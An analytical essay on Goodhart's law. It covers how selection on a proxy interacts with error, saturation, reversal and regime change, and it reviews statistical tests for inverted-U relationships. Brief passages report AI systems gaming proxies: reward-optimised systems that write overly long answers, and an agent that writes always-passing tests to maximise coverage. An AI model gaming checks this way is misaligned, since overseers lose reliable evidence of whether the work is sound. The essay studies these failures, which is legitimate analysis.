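If the error is independent of the target, selecting cases above a cutoff can't push their average target below the population average, no matter how heavy the error's tail is. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa leave the short proof as an exercise.

If the cutoff is 10, cases with an error of +3 pass only if their target is at least 7. Dropping the cases with lower targets can't reduce the average, so those that pass have an average target at least as high as that of all cases with an error of +3. Because error and target are independent, the average target for all cases with an error of +3 is the population average. The same argument works for every other size of error, so the selected group as a whole can't have an average target below the population average.

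The proof also covers choosing the single highest score from a list of independent cases, where the cutoff is the best score among the others. Swapping target and error in the proof shows that selection never lowers the average error, which is the general form of regressional Goodhart.

It does not apply to cases that all share one exact proxy value. Suppose the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the error is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A proxy value of exactly 10 always means a target of 0, which is below the average of 0.5. But the group at 10 or above also includes cases at 11, where the target is 1, so the group's average target is 0.5.

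So if strict selection gives worse results than choosing at random, the error must depend on the target. Suppose an unrelated accident of growth had added three feet to a randomly chosen man and changed nothing else. We would expect him to be an average basketball player. Robert Wadlow, by contrast, would have been far worse than average, because the condition that made him tall also left him without feeling in his legs and feet.

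The curve can bend even when the error depends on the goal in a way that looks fairly harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, so by the usual checks the measure is unbiased and equally precise throughout. Only the tail of the error distribution changes, becoming heavier where the goal is worse. Since the goal in their example can be arbitrarily bad, stricter selection makes its average value fall without limit.

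*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a model in which the goal is never negative and averages 1, and very large errors occur only when the goal is near zero. Suppose the smallest possible error is 1 and the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x². Cases with a proxy value above 100 then have an average goal of about 0.0001. Surprisingly, the average falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a very large error then requires a goal even closer to zero. The paper also covers a goal and error that are jointly normal but correlated. In that case, the average goal still follows a straight line as the proxy increases, and it keeps rising as long as the goal varies more than the error.

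Dependence between the error and the target can do harm even when it makes the proxy more accurate. Kwa and colleagues start with a standard normal target and an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2, so the average target grows without limit as the proxy rises. They then remove the error from every case whose target is more than one standard deviation from the average. The proxy is now exact for all the best cases, but they lose the large positive errors that had helped them reach the highest proxy values. Those values now come almost entirely from middling cases with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average target as 0. It is actually 1, because a normal error still favours the best of the middling cases, but they are right that the average no longer grows without limit.

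Exact independence is probably rare. Thomas and Kwa consider people rating research plans written by an AI. They expect more ambitious plans to vary more in value and to be harder to judge, but they say some excellent plans could be easier to check than mediocre ones, as with formal proofs. Dependence can therefore help or hurt, and the guarantee against doing worse than random depends on assuming independence.

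### Three meanings of "constant"

Much of the disagreement about Goodhart's law comes from people using "the relationship is constant" to mean three different things. It can mean that the mechanism is constant, so that the proxy is the target plus an error from the same distribution at every level of the target. It can also mean that the average-target curve is a straight line, or that the correlation is the same among high scorers as among everyone else. The first two claims are true and the third is false when the proxy and target are jointly normal, while only the first is true for the garbled ratings.

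Lewis's early remark that relationships weaken in the tail is true of the correlation, but a straight curve keeps the same slope there. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* is right that a regressional proxy is no worse at the top of the range when the curve is straight. A garbled rating is purely regressional, because it fails only through selection for independent error, yet ratings above 6 are nearly worthless. Manheim and Garrabrant's word "collapse" didn't suit their own model with normal noise, but it fairly describes what happens to this curve, even though the underlying mechanism doesn't change.

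Garrabrant's advice to choose the highest proxy value when the problem is purely regressional needs a qualification for the same reason. The advice is good when the curve rises, but a constant mechanism doesn't guarantee a rising curve. Independent error does guarantee that the advice is no worse than choosing at random, but a scout who follows it can still choose a player rated 6 over one rated 4 whose expected ability is higher.

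The garbled ratings also extend Lewis's argument against "too much of a good thing" explanations. Even a curve that turns down at the top doesn't establish that being very tall is a disadvantage, because independent, heavy-tailed errors alone can cause the downturn. But such errors can't make the average for everyone above a cutoff lower than the average for the whole population. If a selected group's average is lower, that is evidence of something more than independent error, such as a condition like Wadlow's.

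## Saturation, reversal and new regimes

Independent error can bend the average-target curve even when nothing about the target changes at high proxy values. The curve can also bend because whatever raises the proxy stops raising the target or starts lowering it.

*Saturation* means that further increases in the proxy bring little or no further increase in the target. An abrupt version is

E[V | U = u] = min(u, 3),

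where each unit of proxy up to 3 adds one unit of target and later units add nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. The paper is about reward models, which are programs that learn to predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. Suppose that in the examples a reward model learns from, longer answers are always better. The model will then score longer answers higher at any length, although at some point the extra words stop improving them. The paper also reports that some AI systems wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. That goes beyond saturation, because the extra length made those answers worse.

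In a *reversal*, increases in the proxy beyond some point go with decreases in the target. One example is

E[V | U = u] = u − u²/10,

which rises to 2.5 at a proxy value of 5 and is back to 0 at 10. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a university department that measures its research by counting publications. Publishing more helps at first. But time is limited, so the staff start to publish variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Under saturation, the highest count would be no better than a moderately high one. After a reversal, it is worse.

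In a *new regime*, a different mechanism produces the extreme proxy values, as a pituitary disorder produced Robert Wadlow's height. If a share p(u) of the cases at proxy value u come from the second mechanism, then

E[V | U = u] = (1 − p(u))·m₁(u) + p(u)·m₂(u),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average targets under the two mechanisms. The garbled ratings follow the same formula, with the clerk's mistakes as the second mechanism.

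An example from Belenky and colleagues fits the description of a new regime. *Test coverage* is the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Programmers who write tests to catch mistakes usually test their code better when they cover more of it. An AI agent told to maximise coverage may write tests that run every line and always pass, without checking whether the program's logic is right. A programmer who kept adding tests to catch mistakes would not end up with tests like these, however many she wrote.

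Saturation and reversal describe the shape of a curve, while a new regime describes the cause of that shape, so the same example can be both a reversal and a new regime. A new regime can also make the curve jump upward if the second mechanism produces better cases.

### Model insufficiency and change in regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart differently. In *model insufficiency*, the true relationship between the metric and the goal is the same throughout, but people have fitted it with too simple a formula. In *change in regime*, the relationship itself changes past a threshold. In their formula for this case, the goal equals the metric plus one quantity up to the threshold, and the metric plus a different quantity above it.

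In one example of model insufficiency, a program fits a simple polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the data. Suppose the average target value V is really u − 0.01u³, where u is the proxy value. At u = 2, the cubic term is only 0.08, so the straight line V = u fits well. At u = 8, the line predicts 8, but the true average is 2.88. Selecting for high proxy values makes the cubic term important without changing the underlying relationship.

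One of their examples of a change in regime is the relationship between height above the ground and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. This is the lowest part of the atmosphere, where friction with the ground slows the wind. A company that used height as a proxy for wind speed when choosing how tall to build its wind turbines could make either mistake.

Over open grassland, wind speed in the lowest hundred metres rises roughly with the logarithm of height. If the wind speed is 5 metres per second at 10 metres, a typical logarithmic rule gives about 6.2 at 40 metres and 7.0 at 100 metres. A company that measured only at 10 and 40 metres and drew a straight line through the two points would expect 8.6 at 100 metres. This is model insufficiency, because the same rule holds at all three heights and a straight line is too simple to describe it.

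A company using the logarithmic rule would be right about the wind at 100 metres, but the rule doesn't hold several kilometres up. There the ground no longer slows the wind, which depends mainly on differences in air pressure and the Earth's rotation. In tropical cyclones, the relationship even reverses. The average wind strengthens with the logarithm of height over the lowest 200 metres, peaks at about 500 metres, and then gradually weakens up to 3 kilometres.

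In Manheim and Garrabrant's other wind example, the measuring instrument may read too low when the wind is stronger than its design allows, so the relationship between measured wind speed and damage changes at the top of its range. Suppose an instrument is accurate up to 40 metres per second and shows 40 for anything stronger. Its readings of 40 then include winds of 50 and 60, and the average damage at that reading is far worse than one would predict from the lower readings. Wind still damages buildings in the same way, but the instrument no longer registers increases in wind speed. Here the proxy understates the target, so a changed relationship doesn't always mean that the target is lower than the proxy predicts.

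Very strong winds often break the instruments that measure them. Powell, Houston and Reinhold (1996), in *Hurricane Andrew’s Landfall in South Florida. Part I*, list 34 sources of wind measurements for Hurricane Andrew, which struck in 1992. Only ten survived with a complete record. Another ten failed partway through, and the other fourteen left no usable record, in some cases for reasons unrelated to the wind, such as staff dismantling the station beforehand. On one common design, the wind unscrewed the pipe that held the instrument. The two highest surface readings came from instruments whose masts collapsed soon afterwards, so they could not measure later winds, though Powell and colleagues believe those winds were not significantly higher.

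Manheim's follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, describes extremal failures as mistakes of overoptimisation that people should be able to avoid, provided they can detect when the regime changes. This seems more plausible for model insufficiency than for a change in regime, since data from a wider range or a more flexible formula would eventually reveal the true curve, although Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the exact shape of a relationship is hard to find from a limited range. A change in regime is harder to avoid because the company could know the rule for the lowest hundred metres perfectly and still not know where it ends. To find that out, it would need to know something about the atmosphere higher up.

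### Has a curve that was always bent "changed"?

The curve u − 0.01u³ follows one formula at every proxy value, so on one view the relationship has not changed. It was always curved, and the only error was fitting a straight line to part of it. On this view, the relationship changes only when the regime does, and model insufficiency is a mistake about a constant relationship.

The other view starts from what people knew when they chose the proxy. They had learned that raising the proxy by one unit raises the target by one unit, which stops being true at high values. Someone deciding how hard to push the proxy needs to know whether that rule still holds, and being told that a more complicated formula would have covered both ranges doesn't help them. One reader of Garrabrant's taxonomy suggested the name "nonlinear Goodhart" for such cases. People usually observe a correlation only near current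 values, and any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough range, so they tend to think of the relationship as a straight line.

Both views have a weakness. The first depends on what counts as a single rule, since even a sudden change at a threshold can be written as one formula with two parts, as Manheim and Garrabrant do. The second depends on the range of data people have seen. Someone with data only up to 2 would say that the cubic curve changes at higher values, while someone with data up to 10 would already have known its shape.

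The definition of a changed relationship as one where the rule for ordinary values fails at extreme values follows the second view. This definition seems more useful for deciding how far to trust a proxy, but it means that a relationship is only ever "changed" relative to some range of experience. Anyone who claims that a relationship has changed should therefore specify the range the original rule came from.

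Even in a well-studied physical case, it can be hard to tell whether there is one curve or two. Hurricane models depend on how strongly wind drags on the sea. For a long time, measurements supported the standard formula only up to about 28 metres per second. For stronger winds, modellers assumed that the drag coefficient, which relates wind speed to the force on the water, would keep rising. Instruments dropped into tropical cyclones later showed that it levels off at about 33 metres per second. We could say that a single curve bends there and the modellers fitted it too simply. But modelling studies attribute the levelling off to the effects of waves, so we could also say that the sea enters a new regime in hurricane winds. Both descriptions fit the measurements, and the extrapolation was wrong under either one.

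### How saturation depends on the scale

Whether a curve saturates can depend on the units of the proxy. Suppose some benefit equals the base-10 logarithm of a person's income in dollars. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 adds 0.30 to the benefit, but going from $100,000 to $110,000 adds only 0.04. The curve flattens when plotted against dollars, but it is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of dollars, because every tenfold increase in income adds 1 to the benefit.

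Both plots are correct, and the better one depends on what it takes to raise the proxy. A charity that gives people cash pays the same for each extra dollar whatever the recipient's income, so the flattening of the curve in dollars should matter to it. If someone's income grows by a steady percentage each year, the logarithm of that income rises by the same amount each year, and the benefit grows steadily too.

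Changing the units of the proxy can remove gradual flattening but not complete saturation. For example, the curve min(u, 3) is flat from 3 upwards, and stretching or squeezing the proxy scale leaves it flat.

A reversal also remains after any relabelling of the proxy that keeps its order. On the curve u − u²/10, the average target is 2.5 at a proxy value of 5 and 1.6 at 8. If we replace 5 and 8 with their logarithms, squares or ranks, the larger number still goes with the smaller target. For the same reason, such relabelling never changes which case has the highest proxy value. A scout who ranks players by height chooses the same man whether he measures in inches or the logarithm of inches.

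The scale of the target matters too. Neth asks which conditions for harm from maximising a proxy would still hold if we changed the numbers assigned to outcomes but kept their order from worst to best. He considers a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. Their condition for harm requires a target with no lower limit. Converting an unlimited scale to one between 0 and 1 adds a lower limit without changing which outcomes are better, so the condition no longer holds.

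Neth proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some feature the proxy ignores starts above its minimum, and that every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. For the department, this could mean that no number of publications would make up for papers with no significance at all. The condition depends only on which outcomes are worse than the starting point, so the units don't matter.

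Each outcome in Neth's model has a single target value. When cases with the same proxy value have different target values, changing the target's scale can change whether the average target rises or falls as the proxy increases. Suppose every case at one proxy value has a target of 4, while at a higher proxy value half the cases have a target of 0 and half have 9. The average rises from 4 to 4.5. If we measure the target by its square root instead, the average falls from 2 to 1.5. Anyone who claims that the average target reverses therefore needs to justify the units used for the target, although the proxy's units make no difference.

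### A boundary that overrides the correlation

Garrabrant's example of correlated points inside a circle produces a reversal without changing the formula for the correlation. Suppose proxy and target are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and no point can be more than 5 standard deviations from the centre. Without the circle, the targets at proxy value u would follow a bell curve with mean 0.8u and standard deviation 0.6. The circle removes targets above √(25 − u²) or below −√(25 − u²).

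The lower limit hardly matters except very close to the edge, so the average of the remaining targets is approximately

0.8u − 0.6·φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (√(25 − u²) − 0.8u)/0.6.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. At a proxy value of 4, the circle allows targets up to 3, so z is −0.33 and φ(z)/Φ(z) is about 1.02. The average is therefore 3.2 − 0.61, or about 2.6.

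| Proxy | Average target without the circle | Highest target the circle allows | Average target inside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

Up to a proxy value of 3, the curve is within 0.01 of the straight line. It peaks at about 2.7, near a proxy value of 3.7, and then falls to zero. According to *Embedded Agency*, with weak optimisation, people may not be able to foresee an extremal failure at all. In this example, the circle removes about one point in 5,000, and the correlation among the remaining points is still 0.80.

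Near the edge of the circle, the correlation has little effect on the average target. At a proxy value of 4.8, the average target is about 1.0 with a correlation of 0.5 and about 1.4 with a correlation of 0.95. The higher correlation adds less than half a point because no target at that proxy value can exceed 1.4. Without the circle, the averages would be 2.4 and 4.6. At a proxy value of 5, the boundary forces the target to zero whatever the correlation.

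Random sampling rarely reaches that part of the curve. About one point in 20,000 has a proxy value above 3.7, where the average target peaks, and we would need to draw about 400 billion points to expect one above 4.8. Someone choosing among a few thousand candidates would not notice the problem, but a method that moves step by step towards higher proxy values could reach the edge much sooner.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study such a method in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn a reward. The paper represents each way the program could behave by how often it would take each action in each situation. These frequencies locate the behavior as a point in a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The true reward rises fastest in one fixed direction through this solid, and the proxy reward rises fastest in another.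 If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving from the interior straight along the proxy's direction raises both rewards.

When the path reaches a face of the solid, it must turn and follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction leads away from the true reward, the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward fell after reaching a peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Such reversals are therefore common in their setting, but we can't infer how often they happen in practical systems, because the worlds and rewards were generated at random. During a run, the angle between the two rewards stayed the same, and only the directions in which the program could still move changed.

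Neth gives an even simpler example. Suppose the value of an outcome is happiness plus beauty, and limited resources require that 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty is at most 20. We start with 3 of each, for a total value of 6, and maximise happiness alone. If beauty stays at 3 for as long as possible, the total rises to about 6.6 before the resources run out. After that, beauty falls by more than happiness rises. Happiness ends at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a total of 4.25.

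Each unit of happiness is always worth one unit of value, but past a certain point people can't get more happiness without giving up more beauty. The reversal doesn't always leave them worse off than when they started. If they start with 2 units of each, for a total of 4, the same final outcome is a small improvement.

### The dispute about sugar

Garrabrant's example of extremal Goodhart is the taste for sugar. When humans evolved, sugar was scarce, and eating it was correlated with better nutrition and survival. People later got good at obtaining sugar, ate far too much of it, and became less healthy.

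A reader objected that our ancestors would have benefited from Twinkies if they'd had them. Sugar was an accurate guide to the calories they needed, and the problem is that evolution gave us an open-ended taste for something harmful in large amounts. The reader suggested fruit colours as an example instead, because bright colours once indicated vitamins and breeders have since learned to produce the colours without the vitamins. Fruit colour is a proxy that someone can manipulate, whereas sugar is an accurate proxy used with a wrong picture of the world.

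Garrabrant replied that the example works because sugar benefited our ancestors. Humans evolved to treat sugar as good when there was little of it, and that rule failed once people could get a lot.

Another objection is that extrapolating beyond one's data is not a Goodhart failure. In this narrower use of the term, a Goodhart failure occurs when the signal stops tracking the thing of value even though one of them stays within its familiar range. Artificial sweeteners are an example, because they provide an ordinary amount of sweetness without the calories.

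Part of this disagreement is about which proxy and target each side has in mind. If sweetness is the proxy and calories are the target, the proxy works for sugar, because more sugar always provides more calories. It fails for sweeteners, even at ordinary levels, because they produce sweetness by a different mechanism. If the amount of sugar is the proxy and health is the target, as Garrabrant intended, the relationship reverses at high amounts. The same amount might have harmed an ancestor too, so the relationship seems to have always had this shape, and evolution's mistake resembles model insufficiency.

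The rest of the disagreement is about the word "Goodhart". Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between past data and present conditions is not always a Goodhart failure. He counts it as one when optimisation has made the proxy large and conditions differ because it is large.

This test is reasonable, but it depends on how the extreme value arose as well as on the shape of the curve. A person who eats too much sugar because it tastes good is an example of extremal Goodhart. A shipwrecked sailor with only a cargo of sweets to eat may suffer the same harm from the same amount, but this is not a Goodhart failure, because he didn't choose his food for its sugar. The modellers who extrapolated the drag on the sea made a similar mistake about a curve, but it wasn't a Goodhart failure either, because nobody had selected the hurricanes for their wind speed.

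## Telling the two apart in data

People most often mistake a constant relationship for a changed one by comparing how well the top scorers did with how high they ranked on the proxy. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants, hires all of them, and later finds a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and job performance. The ten highest scorers are the top 1 percent on the test, but their performance averages only about the 91st percentile. A constant relationship with a correlation of 0.5 would produce this gap, so the gap isn't evidence that the test stops working at the top.

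But the ten scored about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a straight line with a slope of 0.5 predicts that their performance will average about 1.33 above it, at the 91st percentile, which is how they performed. The employer should compare them with this prediction and fit the line to the other 990 people, because including the top ten would pull the line towards their own results. If the ten had averaged 1.0 instead, the shortfall of 0.33 would still be weak evidence of a change in the relationship, since luck alone typically moves the average of ten people by about 0.27.

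The same mistake occurs at the bottom of a scale. Researchers studying unconscious perception may select people who scored badly on a test of whether they saw an image, then look for signs that the image affected them anyway. Some of those people saw the image and scored badly by chance, so the effect may not be unconscious. *Progressing, not regressing* proposes a correction and criticises an earlier one for addressing the different question of whether the relationship departs from a straight line.

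### Slopes on either side of a cut

The simplest test is to divide the cases at some proxy value and fit a line to each part. The division has to be on the proxy because selecting cases by proxy value doesn't change the slope of a constant linear relationship, but selecting them by target value does.

In *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings*, Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011) used this test on the idea, popularised by Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers*, that ability stops mattering once people have enough of it. According to *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011), a blog post about the study, they had data on 170,286 people and compared slopes in four segments, divided at the mean and at one standard deviation on either side of it. Most of the people were students at 110 colleges, and the College Board had collected their admission test scores and first-year grades (Association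 for Psychological Science, *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?*). Performance kept rising with ability in all four data sets, and the link was commonly stronger at the top of the ability range than at the bottom.

This is good evidence against levelling off, but the method has two weaknesses. The colleges had already chosen their students, and low scorers who get in, like short players in the NBA, tend to have other strengths. Those strengths would raise their grades and flatten the bottom of the curve, so some of the contrast between top and bottom could come from admissions. The top segment is also wide. Under a bell curve, fewer than one in a hundred of the people above +1 are above +3, so a downturn above +3 would hardly change the segment's slope.

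A *ceiling effect*, where a scale can't register differences near its top, can distort the slopes too. If many people get the highest possible grade, grades will level off even if learning keeps increasing. Arneson and colleagues checked that ability scores did not bunch up at the top.

### Why a quadratic curve finds peaks that aren't there

The usual test for a bend adds a squared term to the line:

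V = a + bU + cU².

Researchers then check whether c is negative and *statistically significant*, which by convention means that chance alone would produce an estimate so far from zero less than 5 percent of the time. If it is, they often conclude that the relationship is an inverted U, which rises and then falls. But a quadratic curve with a negative c has to turn down somewhere, so the fitted curve can have a peak even when the data only level off.

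A reader of Andrew Gelman's *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) gave an example. Let the proxy be the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and let the target be the logarithm of the proxy. The target always rises with the proxy, but the best-fitting quadratic peaks at about 82.5. The quadratic accounts for 93 percent of the variance and its squared term is highly significant, so the summary statistics don't show that the peak is spurious. Stretching the range by multiplying every proxy value by ten doesn't help, because this only adds a constant to the logarithm and the peak stays about four-fifths of the way along.

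Gelman's post concerns a 2005 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who reported an inverted U between competition in an industry and the number of patents it produces. Their fitted curve falls to about 2.5 at the highest level of competition, where the plotted data average about 8. Gelman guesses that the gap comes from adjusting for industry and year. He says the paper lacks strong evidence for the inverted U, but he doesn't say the inverted U is false.

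A fitted quadratic can turn down at high values because of cases at low values. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) examined a survey in which 188 workers rated how much they used AI and their supervisors rated their creativity. The published curve suggested that moderate use was best, but 38 percent of the workers rated their use between 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale, and fewer than 10 percent rated it above 6. Creativity rose steeply between 1 and 2 and then flattened, and a quadratic can follow that pattern only by turning down later. When Simonsohn dropped the workers below 2 and kept everyone at the top, the downturn disappeared.

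Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, designed a stricter test. It requires the fitted slope to be significantly positive at the lowest proxy value and significantly negative at the highest:

b + 2c·u_low > 0 and b + 2c·u_high < 0.

This is the same as requiring that a confidence interval for the peak lie entirely within the data. They applied the test to the Kuznets curve, a supposed inverted U between national income and inequality, using 232 observations from 29 countries. The squared term was 2.9 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance error), but the downward slope at the highest income was only 1.85 standard errors from zero, which just passes. They worked in logarithms; converted to dollars, the peak is at about $5,400 per person, with a confidence interval from about $1,700 to $14,500.

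The test assumes that the relationship is quadratic or follows another formula the researcher chose in advance. Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, point out that this test too would find an inverted U in a logarithmic relationship if the proxy values were spread widely enough.

### The two-lines test

Simonsohn (2017; journal version 2018), in *Two-lines*, proposed a test that needs no such formula. The test fits one line to the low proxy values and another to the high ones. It finds an inverted U only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second is significantly negative. Neither part of the true curve has to be straight, because each line only estimates an average slope.

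The hard part is deciding where to divide the data. According to its documentation, *twolines*, a program that runs the test, fits a smooth curve and finds its most extreme interior point. It then shifts the break by what Simonsohn calls the "Robin Hood" procedure, which strengthens the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. The two lines don't have to meet. If they did, each slope would depend partly on data from the other side of the break, and the test could often find a U where there is none.

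In Simonsohn's simulations, the quadratic test had a *false-positive rate* of up to 100 percent under realistic conditions, even in Lind and Mehlum's stricter form. In the worst cases, it found a U every time although none existed. A valid test at the 5 percent level should do so no more than 5 percent of the time. The first version of the two-lines test also sometimes exceeded this limit. A reader, Yair Heller, found that its rate was about 20 percent in a case where the flat part of the data was noisier than the rest. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for unequal noise. Gelman, who had passed on Heller's message, wrote in *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017) that he didn't really accept the hypothesis-testing framework both men were using.

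The test in *Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood* (Ganz, 2022) may be better than the two-lines test. It compares a curve that can't turn with one that turns exactly once and one that can turn several times. In simulations with 405 curve shapes, it produced fewer false positives than the two-lines test and had more *power*, the chance of detecting a U that really exists.

The two-lines test can detect only a reversal. If the second slope is not significantly negative, the target may still be rising or may have levelled off, or there may be too few cases to tell. A significantly negative slope could still be the result of independent error, as with the clerk's garbled ratings.

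### Break points and flexible curves

Some researchers estimate where a relationship breaks, such as an income above which happiness stops rising. They try many possible breaks and keep the one that fits best, which makes it easy to find a break that doesn't exist. If twenty independent tests each have a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 64 percent. Tests of neighbouring breaks share most of their data, so the chance is lower in practice, but it is still well above 5 percent.

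One remedy is to choose the break using half the data and test it on the other half, though this reduces statistical power. Another, which Quent (2021) considers, is to test a range of breaks and correct for the number of tests. Quent also found that when a simulated curve had no real turning point, its estimated minimum was often at the very edge of the data, so he looked only at the middle 80 percent. This is sensible, but it excludes the top tenth of cases, where an extremal failure is most likely to begin. Break-point models also have a sharp corner built in, so fitting one will produce a corner even if the curve flattens smoothly.

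Flexible curves, such as splines (short polynomial pieces that join smoothly), assume neither a corner nor a single peak. They can also bend to fit noise, so researchers usually fit them to part of the data and check how well they predict the rest. Checking against a random sample is a weak test of the fit at the highest proxy values. If the correlation is 0.5 and the target stops rising at a proxy value of 2, for example, using a straight line instead adds only about 0.2 percent to the average squared prediction error, because few cases are above 2 and most of those are only just above it. A more informative test is to fit the curve without the cases that have the highest proxy values, then check whether it predicts them.

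Simonsohn warns that the amount of smoothing can decide whether a U appears. *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019) offers formal tests for flexible curves, but these tests assume a U-shape unless the data contradict it. With few cases at the top, passing such a test is weak evidence of a U-shape.

### Second measurements and experiments

None of these tests shows why a curve bends, but a second, independent measurement of the target can help. Suppose the scout gives a trial to players rated 6, whose average skill is only 0.34. If the clerk's mistakes are responsible, the trial should reveal two groups, with about 91 percent of the players averaging close to zero and the other 9 percent averaging about 3. If very high ratings instead went with some real handicap that affected everyone, we would expect a single group of poor players.

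The scout can also check whether the errors are independent of skill. He estimates each error by subtracting the player's trial result from the player's rating, and then compares the errors of good and bad players. If the mechanism is constant, huge errors should be equally common in both groups. He needs a separate trial to sort the players, because if he used the same trial for both steps, a lucky performance would make a player look more skilled and his error look smaller.

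A different kind of measurement can also expose a ceiling effect. If supervisors' ratings level off but sales figures keep rising, the problem is probably the rating scale.

An experimenter can assign proxy values at random, so that other differences between the cases can't explain the result. But the experiment measures the effect of changing the proxy, which may differ from what a naturally high value indicates, as with the platform shoes. Someone who plans to push the proxy up needs to know that effect, and trials that randomly assign patients to treatment targets measure it.

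### Can a team have too much talent?

Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014), in *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*, claimed that beyond some point, adding top players makes a team worse, because the stars compete for status and coordinate badly. Most people seem to believe otherwise. When Swaab and colleagues asked 37 volunteers to predict a firm's performance, the volunteers expected it to be highest when nearly all employees were top talents.

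The evidence came from three sports. The peaks in the table follow from the coefficients that Swaab and colleagues report without control variables.

| Sport | Observations | Top talent | Success | Peak of fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 415 national-team records from two World Cup qualifying periods | Share of players at elite clubs | FIFA ranking points | 60% top talent |
| Basketball | 297 NBA team-seasons, 2002–2012 | Share of players in the league's top third by estimated wins added | Share of games won | 51% |
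| Baseball | 300 team-seasons, 2002–2012 | Share of players in the league's top third by wins above replacement | Share of games won | 78% |

Swaab and colleagues predicted a downturn in football and basketball, where players depend on each other, but not in baseball, where they mostly act alone. The squared term was negative and significant in football and basketball. In baseball it was also negative, but not significant once they added control variables, and the curve never turned down within the data. In basketball, talent also had a curved relationship with a measure of coordination based on assists, shooting accuracy and defensive rebounds.

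On average, 7 percent of a national team's players were at elite clubs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the football peak, at 60 percent, is more than three standard deviations above the mean.

Nelson and Simonsohn objected that a significant squared term doesn't establish a downturn. They suggested an early form of the two-lines test, which splits the data at the quadratic's peak. Swaab and colleagues proposed running it on all three sports and shared the results. In basketball, the slope after the peak was negative and significant (p = 0.026, meaning that if there were no real slope, chance would produce such a result about 2.6 percent of the time). In football it was not significant (p = 0.53). Simonsohn later found that splitting at the quadratic's peak was the least powerful of the methods he tried for setting the break, which makes the football result less informative.

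In *Never Too Much*, Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the ten seasons of basketball data and again found a significant squared term, with a peak at 52 percent top talent. Only 27 of the 297 team-seasons were beyond the peak. When they used Simonsohn's newer procedure to set the break, the slope after it was flat.

They then collected 64 seasons of data, with 1,417 observations. The squared term was still significant, but the peak moved to 62 percent, close to the highest share in the data (67 percent), and only 13 team-seasons were above it. The second slope was now significantly positive. In virtually all of their analyses, a curve that flattens but never falls, most often a logarithm, fitted better than the quadratic. Success also rose with talent when they used other measures of player skill.

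The reanalysis seems convincing for these teams. The disagreement over the ten-season data depends on where the break is, but the larger data set is evidence against the original claim. Even the original curve implied little harm. By Gula and colleagues' estimates for the ten seasons, the most talented team, at 64 percent, would have a win rate about two percentage points below that of a team at the peak, a difference of less than two games in an 82-game season.

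The flattening is harder to interpret. Some of it could be a ceiling effect, because no team can win more than all of its games. Estimated wins added is also calculated from the same games as the team's record, so good coaching could raise both. The data contain no truly independent measurement. Since no team in 64 seasons had more than 67 percent top players, the title *Never Too Much* overstates the evidence.

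### How many tail cases a test needs

Suppose the slope is r for most of the population but only r/2 above some cutoff. To detect this, we can fit a line to the cases above the cutoff and compare its slope with r. If there are n such cases, their scatter around the line is √(1 − r²), and their proxy values have a variance of s², then the slope's standard error is √(1 − r²)/(s√n). For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the difference of r/2 has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

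n ≈ 31.4·(1 − r²)/(r²·s²).

For a normally distributed proxy, s² is about 0.114 above +2 and 0.071 above +3.

| Correlation | Cutoff | Cases needed above the cutoff | Population needed to supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +2 | 155 | 6,800 |
| 0.5 | +2 | 820 | 36,000 |
| 0.3 | +2 | 2,800 | 122,000 |
| 0.5 | +3 | 1,300 | 990,000 |

These figures assume that the slope below the cutoff is known. Arneson and colleagues' largest data set, with more than 150,000 students, would have about 3,400 above +2 if scores followed a bell curve, which is enough for a correlation of 0.3. They say earlier studies could not detect departures from a straight line at the top, and the table makes this plausible.

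We can sometimes manage with fewer cases. With a correlation of 0.5 and a cutoff of +2, about 370 are enough if we know where the bend is and assume that the curve doesn't jump there, because the fit can then use the target's level as well as its slope. If an experimenter can set the proxy to 2 for half the cases and 4 for the other half, about 94 are enough.

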